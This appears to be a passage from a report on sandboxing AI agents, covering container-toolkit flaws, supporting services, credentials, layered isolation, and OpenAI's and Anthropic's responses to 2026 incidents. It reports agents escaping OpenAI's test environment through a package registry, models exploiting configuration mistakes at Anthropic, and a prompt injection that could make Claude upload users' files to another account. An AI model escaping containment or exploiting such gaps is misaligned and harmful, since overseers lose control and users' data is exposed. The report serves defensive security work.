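The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) describes CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in toolkit versions 1.16.1 and earlier that could expose the host's files. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* records a second flaw of the same class, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* records a third, which NVIDIA fixed in version 1.19.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists the third flaw's publication date as July 1, 2026 and its severity score as 8.5.

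Another flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, was in the code that prepares a container to start. According to GCVE, it could let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), an advisory for European research computing centers, listed a severity score of 9.0 and gave the centers one week to update the toolkit, remove it, or apply a temporary protection.

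Many agents can run without this toolkit. The model usually runs on a separate inference server, so a sandbox that only edits files or runs ordinary programs needs no GPU. Operators can leave the toolkit off the machines that host these sandboxes, which keeps its future flaws from affecting them.

### Why supporting services belong to the boundary

A sandbox without an internet connection may still connect to services that have one. In July 2026, flaws in a package registry gave agents at OpenAI a way out of their test environment. OpenAI had used internal mirrors, which are local copies of public package registries, so its research containers would not need to contact those registries directly. Some workloads could also read websites through a web cache, which stores copies of pages.

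An agent that takes over a service its sandbox can reach may gain all of that service's connections and keys. The service is therefore part of the containment boundary, even if it runs on another machine. The same applies to a credential store, which can turn a small break-in into access to many other systems. In its advisory *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, tells operators to patch and monitor any registry or cache that a test sandbox can reach.

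Outside services that an operator has approved need the same scrutiny. Cowork's network filter had to allow connections to Anthropic's API, the service through which software uses Claude, but this API also accepts file uploads. An outside researcher told Anthropic that a prompt injection in a malicious document could therefore make Claude upload the user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The filter correctly allowed the address, but the engineers had not considered everything that someone could do there.

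Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that relays only requests with the current session's token, which blocks uploads to another account. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting access to every function available there.

It also found that established isolation software such as gVisor and the hypervisors held up in its products, while the network filter it had written in-house failed. Companies have good reason to prefer widely tested components, although the flaws in runc show that these need prompt updates too.

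Supporting services can have their own sandboxes. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026), a post on gVisor's own blog, shows how to run three agents, the software that serves their models and a chat server in separate gVisor sandboxes. A flaw in the chat server then does not directly expose the agents' files, but an intruder there could still send the agents malicious instructions because they exchange messages through it.

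### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. For example, a scheduling agent might need one user's calendar but not everyone's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own identity, so that an administrator can trace its actions and revoke its access separately. They also recommend checking permissions at every request. If a system checks only at start-up, an attacker who takes over the agent later can keep using the original approval.

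Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. Cowork leaves the user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a token with limited rights for one session. A proxy can also hold a key outside the sandbox and add it to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without access to the key. An intruder could still misuse the service through the proxy, but could not copy the key and use it elsewhere.

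If a credential must enter the sandbox, it should expire soon. The agencies recommend credentials that last only as long as the job, and new ones for each high-impact action. Short lifetimes mainly limit how long an attacker can use a stolen credential after leaving the sandbox.

Key expiry is less effective against an intruder who stays on the machine, because they can steal each new key as it arrives. Least privilege helps whether or not the intruder stays. IMDA recommends combining expiry with least privilege, and keeping any long-lived secrets in a system built to protect them.

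### When two layers share a weakness

Operators often combine several layers of isolation, hoping one will hold if another fails. As with shared credentials, the extra layers help much less if they can fail for the same reason.

Suppose a sandbox and a network filter each fail to stop 1% of attempts to get past them. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% × 1% of attempts, or one in 10,000.

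Now suppose the two layers also share a weakness, such as an administrator account that can turn off both. If an intruder can exploit that weakness in 0.5% of attempts, the total is:

0.5% + (99.5% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.51%

That is about 51 in 10,000, and the shared weakness accounts for nearly all of them. The table shows how different improvements change the total.

| Change | Chance of getting past every layer |
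|---|---|
| None | 0.51% |
| Add a third layer with a 1% failure rate and the same shared weakness | 0.50% |
| Halve the shared weakness to 0.25% | 0.26% |
| Add a third layer with a 1% failure rate and no shared weakness | 0.005% |

An operator with a budget for one more containment layer should therefore first check what it would share with the existing ones. For example, nested containers may depend on the same kernel, and two network filters may take their rules from the same server.

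These percentages are only illustrative. In practice, the chance would also change from one attempt to the next, because attackers, and agents that share what they learn, can reuse a method that works.

### OpenAI's redesign

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI began requiring small virtual machines for all workloads in the research environment from which agents had escaped. It initially denied those workloads all outgoing network access. It also cut them off from the package registry, which it later removed from the environment.

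OpenAI's longer-term design assumes that an intruder may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk or untrusted code has to run in a virtual machine, which removes the shared kernel. Separate network controls at the sandbox and across the cluster then restrict that code. OpenAI is also adding measures to stop a compromised service from changing the network rules that apply to it.

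OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a web cache that some tasks need. That cache is the part of the design most like the old registry. If it has a serious flaw, the virtual machine will not help, and both network controls may allow the traffic because they permit connections to the cache. OpenAI says it is adding intrusion detection to approved connections and checking them for unusual amounts of outgoing data, which could limit the damage.

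OpenAI is also building a tool to stop evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, which would let staff halt every copy of a test without first finding each machine it runs on. Shutting down the workloads that used the main group of models involved took until July 23, and staff found and stopped one more version six days later. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.

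These changes address the main weaknesses the incident revealed. Some were still in development when OpenAI described them, and the company has not published results on how well the finished design works. It plans to have its own models test the controls regularly, which is useful because a later change to the network could undo a protection that once worked.

### How Anthropic's changes compare

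The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July began with an internet connection left open by mistake, so stronger virtual machines alone would not have prevented them. Anthropic admits it had relied mostly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | "More robust isolation" for high-risk internal cybersecurity tests |
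| Outgoing traffic | Approved destinations only, with separate controls at two levels | Blocked by default on computing clusters |
| Internal services | Isolated, restricted or replaced | Some shared services retired; others must verify each other's identity |
| Response to an escape attempt | Alerts staff, who can stop the run | Blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Checks on isolation | Its models look for flaws in research systems | Unreleased models try to escape the sandbox |

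Most of Anthropic's changes to its clusters and internal services came from a security program that started in April, before the company discovered the incidents. The program moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. It largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. This problem is common with supporting systems, since a company can secure its main servers and still leave a connected environment exposed.

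Anthropic's monitor can act faster than OpenAI's alerts because it blocks an action before the action runs. But it relies on a model, so it can make mistakes. Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox software. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, although none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

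### Government guidance

In May 2026, two months before the incidents became public, the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommended overlapping controls, separate areas for high-risk agents, and logs that agents cannot change. It also advised organizations to manage AI system security within their existing security programs, because these systems run on ordinary software and networks.

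In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. A first repair may not close every way out, as OpenAI found in July. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the agencies' document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

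The US practices define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits. The definition excludes cases where an attacker directs the agent, for example through prompt injection. The distinction helps determine what went wrong, but an operator needs the same isolation in either case.

Other governments have given similar advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the UK's cybersecurity agency recommended sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) describes Canadian recommendations from December on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong.

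### Keeping agents useful

The safest sandbox has no network, no credentials and no valuable files, but an agent in it can do little work. The sandbox where Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service comes close to this. It has no access to the user's computer, and its files disappear after the session. A coding assistant with the same limits could not work directly on a developer's project.

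Operators can supply some of what an agent needs before it starts. If they know which packages a task requires, they can install them in the sandbox and leave out the connection to a registry. They can also copy in the relevant data instead of giving the agent access to a whole database. This suits repeated, predictable tasks but works less well for research or debugging, where the agent may discover partway through that it needs something else.

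For tasks that require installing packages, a mirror that offers only approved packages and cannot fetch anything else from the internet is safer than one that downloads whatever an agent requests. Someone has to keep the mirror up to date, and the agent may have to wait for a missing package. Web access is harder to restrict without making it less useful. Stored pages are enough for some tasks, but an agent that checks current prices or news needs live ones. OpenAI plans to decide case by case whether to allow live pages for other research workloads.

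Governments and AI companies disagree about how much access agents should have. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organizations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, a level of access it would have refused a year earlier. It argues that the more capable agents become, the more is lost by not using them.

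The agencies' rule is the better starting point for most organizations, which have fewer security engineers than Anthropic and may not know every service their agents can reach. But it is too strict to keep permanently, because an agent can do sensitive work with limited risk if its access is narrow and people can undo its mistakes. For example, an agent that suggests changes to a copy of a customer database needs far less trust than one that edits the original.

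Security companies are also looking for protections beyond sandboxes, partly because they want to control agents without making them less useful (Sabin, 2026, *Forget the sandbox*). Human approval will remain an option, but it works best for a few consequential actions, such as deleting important records or opening a new network connection. The person approving also has to understand the request. Many developers can judge whether a command is dangerous, but users of Anthropic's Cowork often can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork fixed limits instead of asking them to approve each command.
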